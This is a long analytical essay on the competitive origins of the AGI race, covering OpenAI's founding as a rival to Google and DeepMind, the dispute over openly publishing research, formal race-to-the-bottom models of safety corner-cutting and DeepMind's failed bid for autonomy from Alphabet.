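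Google and OpenAI may have been bidding for Sutskever for different reasons. Google had paid a great deal for him and would naturally try to keep him, whatever it thought of OpenAI's fears. OpenAI's founders wanted him because they didn't want Google to win, rather than for commercial reasons. Companies were already competing for staff, and researchers' pay was rising. Levy (2015), in *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over*, described Google, Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and even car companies such as Toyota scrambling to hire researchers.

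Sutskever became research director and Brockman chief technology officer, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. The donors included Hoffman and Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor, who was now also backing its competitor. Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing business, and the Indian technology company Infosys also contributed. Both companies could hope to gain from better AI, but neither appears in the released emails of 2015 as a reason for starting the laboratory.

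OpenAI said in its announcement that it would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. It wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and as widely distributed "as is possible safely", according to the copy posted that day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). OpenAI's website now has the same sentence without the word "safely". The word is also missing from the drafts that Musk and Altman exchanged on 8 December, so it seems to have been added in the last three days before the launch and removed later.

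The announcement named no rival. Musk was blunter that afternoon, writing to the new team that organisations they knew well had them "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin", but that the team had right on its side.

In the emails released from 2015, the founders name those organisations as Google, DeepMind and Facebook, and never name a country. They mention governments only as possible regulators. Altman promised in May that the project would support all regulation, and in June he discussed his open letter. The first message about China in the collection published by OpenAI dates from July 2017. The lack of earlier messages about China proves little by itself, but Musk was choosing a figure to impress people who knew the competition, by which he meant Google and Facebook. If a Chinese programme had worried him, this would have been a natural place to mention it.

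Google was a reasonable choice of main rival. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, agreed in his deposition that Google was by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015.

### Was it safe to publish everything?

OpenAI's founders wanted to counter Google's dominance by spreading the technology widely. In his launch interview with Levy, Musk said there were two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a few, and that many was probably better. Levy asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to contain a dangerous one in the same way. He said nothing could counteract a single, vastly more powerful AI if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. He also said that everything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone.

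Six days after the launch, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that this policy could get everyone killed. His blog, Slate Star Codex, had many readers among people worried about AI. He imagined two developers, Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good tests an AI until confident that it is safe, while Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair contest. The hope had been that the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good, giving Dr. Good a big enough lead to take time for safety.

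Publication gives that lead away. If Dr. Good works out how to build an AI but waits to finish testing before switching it on, Dr. Amoral can download the published work and switch one on at once. The most careless developer then decides how much time there is for safety research. Alexander compared publication to trying to stop one country monopolising nuclear weapons by posting every household instructions that anyone could follow to build a bomb from car parts.

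He acknowledged that his argument depends on two assumptions. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it too quickly for anyone to react. The other is that a powerful AI is difficult to control, so whether anybody can direct it matters more than who owns it. He accepted that OpenAI's approach made the most sense if progress was slow and control was easy, because several groups would then have similar AIs and the main question would be who controlled them. He thought even a world run by Google was a much smaller danger than human extinction.

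Alexander was a little unfair in saying that OpenAI's strategy skipped over the control problem. Altman had told Levy that a single AI might go "off the rails", and having many AIs was supposed to help with that too. The disagreement is about whether the other AIs could stop the one that went wrong. They might if they were about equally powerful and defending was not much harder than attacking. In a hard takeoff, the first AI to pull ahead would become much more powerful than the others, and having published the research would not help.

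Alexander's essay also suggests that some people already saw a race before OpenAI had done any work. From talking to people in the field, he had the impression that competition was intensifying and that several teams were moving faster than anyone had expected. He wondered whether OpenAI was an act of desperation by people who saw no other way to keep up and still do some safety research. He named no teams, so his account is hard to check.

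Hassabis sent the essay to Musk on 2 January 2016, in an email that began by congratulating him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket. He wrote that OpenAI's founders had been praising open source in interviews, but that Musk surely realised it was no "panacea" for the safety problem. He said there were good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world, and he asked for Musk's counter-arguments. An earlier public copy of the email had the sender's name blacked out, but the trial exhibit reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows that Hassabis sent it.

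Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He agreed that if a hard takeoff was coming and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had an overwhelming amount of hardware. But he said OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should share in the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that publishing everything was still right for the short and perhaps the medium term because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup". The thread contains no reply to Hassabis.

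The founders had never agreed among themselves to publish everything, so this was probably not a quick retreat under pressure from Hassabis. In June Altman had written that they would keep discussing what to open-source, and his November plan gave the board a veto over dangerous releases. He had promised Levy much more openness than he had promised Musk. Recruitment probably explains part of the difference, since researchers like to publish and Musk had told Altman three days before the launch that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

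In March 2016, Brockman drafted an answer for a Wired fact-checker, saying that OpenAI might eventually decide not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He still thought that many agents of similar ability could keep a bad actor in check, but he wouldn't claim that OpenAI had all the answers.

Hassabis had a stake in the dispute because he ran the leading laboratory, and a competitor that gave its results away could help others catch up. The argument still deserves consideration. Alexander, who had no laboratory to protect, had also made it, and Sutskever thought it was partly right.

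The size of the danger also depended on who could use a published design. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would require very large computing resources. Sutskever's unscrupulous developer also needed a great deal of hardware. If they were right, a careless amateur could do little with OpenAI's code. But Google had more computers than almost any other organisation, so openness might have given the most help to the company the founders were trying to stop.

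People who worked on AI safety disagreed about all of this. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) thought that more openness was mostly good for society in the short term, but that its later effects were complex. Whether openness was desirable could depend on whether the aim was to benefit people alive now or to count future generations equally. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher who soon joined DeepMind, also saw a case for the founders' side. She wrote in *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values.

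Sutskever's plan to publish less over time addressed the worry about openness, but not the objection that competition itself was dangerous, which Hassabis didn't raise in his email. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later blog post, argued that however dangerous DeepMind might have been on its own, a close competitor made it more dangerous because DeepMind now had to worry about losing. That would be true even if OpenAI published nothing. The founders could reply that Google would have faced no serious check without them, but they would first have to show that a rival could restrain DeepMind without also speeding it up.

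## Why distrust can start a race: the theory

Before OpenAI existed, people already worried that a close competitor would make DeepMind more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this worry into a small mathematical model in October 2013, three months before Google bought DeepMind. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford, published the paper as a report, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016.

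In their model, every team would rather have a safe AI than a disaster, unlike Alexander's Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. The teams still cut corners on safety because each would also rather win than let a rival win.

### A race between two teams

Each team has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

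A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster. The model excludes values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works safely with probability s. So the follower will overtake if s − Δ exceeds (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses s = min(1,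 Δ/e).

With a lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster is 80% at e = 1, 60% at e = 0.5 and zero at e = 0.2. At e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The follower would have to drop to 0.2 to win, which is worth 0.2. Staying behind is worth half of 0.4, also 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the follower could have won at 0.4 and got more than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind.

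Armstrong and colleagues assume that both teams feel the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity matters in this argument. The leader takes fewer precautions because of what it expects the follower to do. A laboratory in DeepMind's position could therefore become less careful even if it bore OpenAI no ill will.

### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, the model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability matters much more than corner-cutting, and the risk is lower.

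Adding teams usually increases the risk. With μ = 1, maximum enmity and public capabilities, the formula in Armstrong and colleagues' paper gives an average risk of 67% for two teams and 83% for five. With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer together, and a team with a small lead can take few safety precautions without losing it. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. Hassabis's singleton plan would have left only one team.

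They also found, to their surprise, that information is dangerous. If no team knows even its own capability, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams therefore choose s = μ/(en), where these effects balance, or full safety if that number is above 1.

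With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, there is no risk in this case. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows its own capability and to 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities. Teams with this information can take risks exactly when it helps them, for example when a rival is close behind.

Both findings have exceptions. When enmity is low and ability matters little, public information can be safer than private information. When ability matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

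The 2013 model also makes OpenAI's promise to publish its research look worse, but for a different reason from Alexander's. He worried that a careless developer would copy the designs. In the model, teams don't copy each other, and the harm comes from their knowing how close the race is.

### When does it pay to enter?

Armstrong and colleagues assume the teams are already racing, so they don't explain why a second team would join. The following calculation extends their formulas to the second team's decision. It is an illustration, not a result from their paper.

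Suppose one developer is working alone. Nobody can overtake it, so it has no reason to skimp on safety and chooses s = 1. An outsider that stays out gets 1 − e. If it enters, both teams draw capabilities at random between 0 and 1, learn each other's, and race as before.

With two teams and μ = 1, the paper's formula for public capabilities gives an average risk of e − e²/3. A direct calculation confirms this. The gap Δ between two random capabilities has density 2(1 − Δ), and the risk is 1 − Δ/e when Δ is less than e. Integrating the product of the two from 0 to e gives the same result.

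The chance of a safe outcome is therefore 1 − e + e²/3. The entrant wins half the time, so a safe outcome is worth 1 − e/2 to it on average, and entering is worth (1 − e/2)(1 − e + e²/3). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same formula for expected payoffs in a race. Entering beats staying out when e² − 5e + 3 < 0, which means e must be greater than (5 − √13)/2, or about 0.70.

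| Enmity | Average risk if the outsider enters | Value of entering | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19% | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 54% | 0.301 | 0.300 |
| 0.9 | 63% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 67% | 0.17 | 0 |

Only strong distrust starts a race here. At e = 0.7, the outsider gains almost nothing by entering, but its entry raises the chance of disaster from zero to 54%. Anyone who doesn't mind which team wins is much worse off.

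The result depends on the entrant not knowing how capable it will be. A team that is sure to come second gets (1 − e) times the leader's safety level, which is at most the 1 − e it would get by staying out. In December 2015 OpenAI was clearly behind, as Musk told his new colleagues. Its entry makes sense in this model only if the founders thought they could catch up, which fits the effort they put into hiring Sutskever.

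The assumption that the lone developer is safe is harder to defend. OpenAI's founders feared both that Google would misuse AGI and that it would be careless. The enmity number covers only the fear of misuse. To include carelessness, suppose that the lone developer's AI works safely with probability q, so that staying out is worth (1 − e)q. If q is below about 0.87, entering is the better choice at every level of enmity. An outsider who put the chance of Google causing a disaster at 15% would have reason to enter even if they didn't much mind who won.

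This defence of OpenAI depends on the assumption that Google would follow the formula for racing teams once it had a competitor. The model includes no way for a rival to make Google safer, and a company that ignored the danger when it had plenty of time seems unlikely to become more careful under pressure.

### Distrust or profit?

"Racing to the Precipice" treats enmity as an assumed number, the same for every team, and doesn't explain where it comes from. It suggests that teams could lower it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects. This is a serious limitation for explaining OpenAI, because a high value need not mean distrust, and the equations are the same whatever the cause. Bova and colleagues suggest that a firm may not much mind losing if the advantage of being first is small. By the same reasoning, a firm that expects the winner to take the whole market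 will mind a great deal, even if it trusts its rival's leaders.

Bova and colleagues studied a different remedy, a "windfall clause", under which every firm promises to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Losing is then less bad for each firm, so the firms behave as if their enmity were lower. Suppose that they pledge half of the winnings, and that a firm sees money going to those causes as 20% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.56. With a lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster falls from 80% to 64%.

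This might work well between two companies that want the same customers, but it would do less for someone who thinks the other side wants to rule the world, as Musk said of DeepMind. Bova and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise.

A race can also start without hostility. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and raises existential risk. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. So a laboratory that races toward something it considers dangerous doesn't necessarily distrust its rivals.

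### How rivals could cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, three researchers at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could push AI companies to spend less on safety than they themselves would like. If the companies all slow down to test their systems, they keep roughly the same places in the race and end up with safer products, but any one of them can gain by testing less than the others.

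In the model, a firm faces four possible outcomes: both firms are careful (a), it is careful alone (b), it is careless alone (c), or both are careless (d). If it thinks the other firm will be careful with probability p, it should be careful when pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d. Five things make a firm more likely to be careful: more trust that the other will be careful, a larger benefit when both are careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from being careless alone, and a worse outcome when both are careless.

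With the invented values a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2, the firm should be careful if it is more than 67% sure that the other firm will be careful too. Askell and colleagues note that enmity makes losing to a rival worse. If that lowers b to −2, the threshold rises to 80%. Distrust probably also makes the firm less sure that its rival will be careful, so it is less likely to reach that threshold.

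They proposed correcting false beliefs about how far the firms' interests conflict, working together on shared research and engineering problems, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding firms for meeting safety standards. They pointed to the American nuclear industry, where operators inspect one another through their own organization. This scheme has a better reputation than a similar one in the chemicals industry, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties.

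The paper treats companies as if they cared only about profit. It presents this as a worst case, on the view that other motives would nearly always favour responsible development. OpenAI is a counterexample, because its founders said they wanted to protect humanity and tried to build AGI before Google for that reason. A founder who sincerely fears a rival may find it harder to slow down than one who only wants money, who might give up profit to avoid a disaster, because losing to that rival would also seem like a disaster.

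Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when two firms that care only about profit would voluntarily hold back. Each can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, restraint is stable and racing at full speed forever is not. At levels of danger in between, either can happen.

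One example falls in that middle range. Two evenly matched firms each get 0.40 if both keep pace with safety research and 0.34 if both race, so both would be better off holding back. But a firm that slows down for a while against a rival that never does gets slightly less than it would by racing, so the two could get stuck in a race that neither wants.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the 2013 report about information. If a firm can hide its new models for a while before releasing them, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts, so cheating becomes more attractive. The conclusions differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep responding to each other, whereas each team in the 2013 model chooses its level of safety only once. Knowing the rival's position helps a team making a single choice decide how much risk to take, but over a longer contest it lets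 a team catch cheating and threaten to race in return. Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the situation of two laboratories that release models year after year, unless one of them expects a sudden breakthrough to end the contest.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies described their position in much the same terms, writing that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. In September 2026, Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed.

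Six days later, four people who paid for AI chatbots sued (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argued that antitrust law allows each company to slow down on its own but forbids the companies from agreeing to do so. If they are right, the law bans the kind of agreement that could work, while still allowing a company to slow down alone, which is unattractive in these models. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman thought OpenAI could begin without an exemption, and he promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators continuing access. Such access would also help rivals check on each other.

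### Do people behave this way?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested some of these ideas on paid volunteers. The game comes from a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which simulated developers who copy whichever strategy earns most. When the race was short and unsafe work was 1.5 times as fast as safe work, unsafe development took over unless it carried more than a 78% risk of losing everything, even though everyone would have done better with safe development once the risk passed 33%.

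The experimenters recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who went furthest won a prize worth £2, which the players split if they tied. But a winner could lose everything earned in the game, with a probability that grew with the share of Unsafe choices. For someone who always chose Unsafe, that probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

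People chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting data, the experimenters had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. They had also expected people's general appetite for risk to affect their choices, but found no sign that it did.

Fernández Domingos and Han's main findings come from analyses they chose afterwards. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the other player's previous move. In the fullest version of the analysis, an Unsafe move by the other player raised the log-odds of an Unsafe reply by 0.61, enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The model they had registered in advance gives a smaller estimate of 0.28, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

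The evidence for the "falling behind" effect in the paper's title is weaker than the evidence that players copy a careless rival. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296 (p = 0.048), which cuts the odds by about a quarter. The effect is no longer significant without a control for the player's first move. It also seems to reverse for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, since the published coefficients add up to slightly more Unsafe play with a larger lead in that group.

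Laboratories may well copy each other too, since they watch each other's releases closely. But the size of the effect among the players is probably a poor guide to its size among laboratories. The players were strangers with an average age of 28 and a few pounds at stake, while a laboratory's decisions pass through boards, lawyers and safety staff. Real races also involve many firms, which can't see exactly how careful the others are being.

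The game also left out distrust. One player's setback did not harm the other, so players had no reason to care whether a rival was careful or what the rival would do with the technology after winning. The experiment put everyone into a race from the start, so its results are much more relevant to why two laboratories might speed up once both are running than to why anyone would found the second one.

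## 2015 to 2021: DeepMind tries to limit Google's control

DeepMind's founders had different aims from Google, which owned the laboratory. For almost six years after the SpaceX meeting in August 2015, they tried to make sure that Google could not decide alone what to do with AGI. Race models usually leave out such conflicts because they treat a laboratory as one player with one set of aims.

*DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article by Hodson that drew on 25 mostly anonymous sources, reports that the two companies had already signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior London barristers, in the year before the sale. If DeepMind ever created AGI, a panel called the Ethics Board would control the core technology. One source told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, and another said that all three founders sat on the panel.

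The founders negotiated another agreement, which suggests the first was not that solid. Mallaby told Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #41*, that Google's side had backed away from its promise and that Hassabis fought a secret three-year legal battle to enforce it. The safety board's only meeting had also shown how little an advisory group could do. Hassabis and Suleyman now wanted oversight built into DeepMind's legal structure so that it would depend less on Google's goodwill.

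Google gave them an opportunity in the same week as the SpaceX meeting, when it announced a new holding company, Alphabet, which would own Google and several smaller businesses. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become one of the separate businesses, as the self-driving car unit Waymo later did. Executives including Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, opposed this. They argued that AI was too strategically important to separate from Google, and that DeepMind's only customer was Google, whereas Waymo could expect many. Hassabis and Suleyman kept negotiating, in talks they called Project Mario.

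### A board with nine seats

Most of what outsiders know about Project Mario comes from Mallaby's biography. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis and also drew on Hassabis's estranged co-founder and rivals, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026). The co-founder's account is a useful check on Hassabis's memory, but DeepMind's founders were all on the same side of these talks, and Alphabet's executives might describe the offers differently.

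The founders proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If the board decided by simple majority and the DeepMind and Alphabet members voted as opposing blocs, the side that got the votes of at least two independents would win. Alphabet could therefore lose a vote about AGI despite owning DeepMind.

Much would therefore depend on who chose the independent members and who replaced them when they left. Finding suitable people must have been hard after two members of the safety board later funded OpenAI. The board would also have had limited power if Alphabet still set DeepMind's annual budget, because Alphabet could cut a project's funding even without the votes to stop it.

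In 2016 the talks produced a term sheet, a short outline of a deal that the parties usually still have to turn into a binding contract. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in the reorganisation, objected that AI was central to Google's products. Google was indeed already using neural networks in search and speech recognition, and the founders' plan might have given outsiders a say over that technology.

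The founders thought AGI was too powerful for one company to control, but Pichai didn't want Google to give up something as useful as AI. Both arguments became stronger as AI improved, so each success at DeepMind probably made a compromise harder. Pichai's motive was commercial, but it had little to do with OpenAI, which had nothing to sell in 2016.

### Threatening to leave

Hassabis and Suleyman also made a plan to leave Google. They wanted to raise $5 billion, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it, although he was also one of OpenAI's first donors. He was therefore probably not trying to make DeepMind fail when he funded OpenAI.

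Hodson found from DeepMind's accounts that it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million in 2017 and lost £282 million, which puts its costs at roughly £336 million, or about $430 million. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted more than eleven years, but Hoffman's pledge alone would have run out in a little over two. In practice the money would have run out sooner, because costs were rising and an independent laboratory would have had to find its own compute. It would also have lost Alphabet, its only customer. DeepMind had been exploring the use of AI in financial trading, which might have given it its own income, but Hassabis never made this a priority and the project faded away.

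Google owned DeepMind's technology, so the founders' threat to leave depended on staff going with them. Hodson reported that many researchers felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and Google would rather have them working semi-independently in London than for Facebook or Apple. But leaving would have been expensive for the founders, who had to stay for a set period to collect everything they were owed from the sale. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had extended that period by two years. Hodson put Hassabis's share at around £100 million.

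The founders' next idea was to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company". The name suggests a company accountable to the world as well as to its shareholders. That fits a later Wall Street Journal report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. It said the founders had sought a legal structure used by nonprofit groups because they believed no single corporation should control such powerful AI. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, Hassabis and other leaders rashly announced a plan to break away from Google, even though they had no signed agreement.

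A second term sheet, in 2018, would have given DeepMind $15 billion over ten years. That is $1.5 billion a year, about three and a half times what it spent in 2017. A guarantee this large would have fixed the main weakness of the nine-seat board, which was that Alphabet could use the annual budget to get its way. It would also have required Alphabet to spend that much on research it didn't fully control.

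The same year, Google quickly absorbed part of DeepMind. Suleyman had set up DeepMind Health in 2016 to build software that would warn British hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse, and had promised that nobody would ever link patient data to Google accounts or services. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later it announced that DeepMind Health would join it. According to documents Hodson cites, DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind replied that everyone had agreed to the move, and that Google could not use the patient data for other products.

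Suleyman had also appointed an independent panel to review the health work. Mike Bracken, a member, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more about appearances than oversight. Several people told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Suleyman had scoffed. A DeepMind spokesperson had no recollection of this, and the panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, defended the panel, saying its members were free to speak publicly. If the story is true, Suleyman refused to give outsiders the kind of authority over his health project that he was asking Google to accept over AGI.

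### How the talks ended

Neither term sheet became a final agreement. Earlier in 2019 Hodson had described Page as DeepMind's sympathiser at the highest level. That December, Page handed the running of Alphabet to Pichai, who had objected in 2016 and already ran Google. The same month Suleyman, the founder who had pushed hardest for an ethics and safety board, left DeepMind for a job at Google.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the talks on 21 May 2021. According to its sources, Hassabis had told staff on a video call in late April that the negotiations were over. He also said that an ethics board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The founders had originally proposed giving Alphabet a third of the seats.

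It is unclear when Google decided to end the talks. Singh (2021) wrote in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that Alphabet called them off in late April, but the Journal's report gives a date only for the announcement to staff. The three-year battle Mallaby describes would also have ended well before 2021 if it began with the first term sheet. Most likely, the serious bargaining took place between 2016 and about 2019, and the talks then drifted until Google formally ended them.

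### Did the talks slow DeepMind down?

In June 2017, while Project Mario was taking up much of the founders' attention, researchers elsewhere in Google published the transformer, a neural network design that processes all the words in a passage together instead of one at a time. OpenAI later built its GPT models on it. DeepMind may have missed such an important invention because its leaders were occupied with legal arguments, but the timing alone does not prove it.

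But OpenAI's founders also spent part of that summer in a dispute about control, and OpenAI still made good use of the transformer. DeepMind's scientific judgement is probably a better explanation. Hidden Forces' *Demis Hassabis and the Quest for Superintelligence*, a summary of an interview with Mallaby, mentions that Hassabis was sceptical early on about both language models and the transformer, so he might well have passed over the transformer even without distractions.

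In its first few years, OpenAI does not seem to have made DeepMind hurry, whatever OpenAI's founders had intended. Hassabis told his staff that DeepMind's technology was better than its competitors'. Mallaby told Pethokoukis that Hassabis was clearly the leader before 2022 and so was free to choose his projects, including four years of work on predicting the shapes of proteins. A laboratory that expected a rival to reach AGI first would have been less likely to choose a project so far from that goal. But Hassabis also had another reason to choose it, since he thought famous scientific results would help his case for independence.

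The bigger effect may have been on beliefs outside DeepMind. Hassabis and Musk agreed that Google's executives should not have sole control of AGI, but because Project Mario was secret, it could not reassure anyone who feared Google. Some researchers who left DeepMind for OpenAI thought a nonprofit was a safer place to build AI than a company owned by Alphabet, so DeepMind's unsolved problem with its owner helped OpenAI recruit.

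Publicity would not have reassured everyone. People who know Hassabis say he wanted independence partly because he thought he was the scientist best placed to build AGI safely. Musk suspected Hassabis of wanting one mind to rule the world, and would have been more worried about a DeepMind that no longer answered to Google.

### Did the safeguards damage trust?

Hassabis and Suleyman had been trying to negotiate "trustless" safeguards, rules that would hold even if the two sides did not trust each other. Hassabis later concluded that the negotiations themselves had damaged trust. This is plausible, because asking for a contract against someone's future misconduct implies that you expect it, and secretly raising billions of dollars to leave shows even greater distrust.

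However, he was judging a deal that had failed. If Alphabet had signed it in 2018, he might have thought a few years of bad feeling were worth it. He also still worked for Google when he made this judgment, and could hardly have said he didn't trust it.

Without formal safeguards, Hassabis had to rely on his own influence, which was considerable but depended on his job. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported. In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), three engineers said that the laboratory was losing some of its independence and that power was moving from London to California. A Google spokesperson disputed this in Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026), insisting that London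 remained central and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. The engineers may be wrong, but a binding agreement would have given them less reason to worry about who held which job.

Hassabis has since looked to governments for the safeguards he couldn't get from Alphabet. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby told Mounk that Hassabis has long favoured an international body, loosely modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to set AI policies for governments to enforce. Unlike a board at DeepMind, such a body could also restrain DeepMind's competitors.

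### Could there have been a single project?

Mallaby thinks AGI was never going to be a single project, contrary to the singleton plan. He told Pethokoukis that the idea seems crazy in retrospect but came naturally in 2010, when AI barely worked and everyone who strongly believed in it could fit into one conference. He thought rivals were certain to appear once the technology started to work, because people are "tribal and disputatious and jealous".

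There is good evidence for this, since Baidu, Microsoft and Facebook were competing for the same researchers before OpenAI existed. Mallaby also pointed out to Mounk that founders kept starting laboratories that were meant to be safer than the last one, which he called "a competitive safety thing". OpenAI's founders did this in response to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders later did it in response to OpenAI.

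But Mallaby is writing with hindsight, and some of his evidence comes from people who helped bring about the outcome. OpenAI is one of the reasons there was no single project, so its existence can't show that a single project was always impossible. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so they are poor evidence of what would have happened without it. Mallaby himself says that individuals had a good deal of freedom until 2022, which would mean that Altman and Musk had a real choice in 2015. Somebody else might have founded a similar laboratory a few years later, but the delay would have given DeepMind a longer head start, which matters in a race.

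"A single project" could also mean either the only organisation in the world doing serious AI research or a single leader far enough ahead to take its time over safety. The first was probably never realistic, but the second was much more so, and DeepMind was arguably in that position for several years. Hidden Forces dates the end of any remaining hope for a singleton to the release of ChatGPT in 2022, seven years after OpenAI's founding.

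Some of Hassabis's own choices also worked against the plan. Around 2019, an OpenAI executive proposed over dinner that if either laboratory got close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two teams should work together. OpenAI wanted to keep both from cutting corners on safety. Hassabis preferred to continue alone. It is unclear whether the promise would have held, but no rival was likely to offer anything closer to his original idea.

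Project Mario would have made a single project less likely as well. If DeepMind had left, Google would still have had Google Brain and a strong reason to build it up as a replacement. There would have been at least three large laboratories instead of two. Hassabis wanted independence from Google and no competitors, but by 2016 he could not have had both. Google combined DeepMind and Brain in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT left it trying to catch up with a competitor. Google DeepMind presented the merger as a way to accelerate its progress.

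## 2016 to 2019: OpenAI seeks the money and computers to match Google

Competition with DeepMind certainly led OpenAI to spend more, though OpenAI may not have made DeepMind work any faster. Between 2016 and 2019, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly compared their organization with DeepMind or Google, and these comparisons usually led to requests for more money.

On 19 February 2016, ten weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk told his co-founders that DeepMind's chance of building AGI rose every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant in the next six to nine months to get talented researchers' attention. In an exchange that OpenAI later published, Sutskever replied that the existing team could manage that, but that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing. He said that top people produced those ideas and that large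 clusters of computers played "a less important role".

### Paying for researchers

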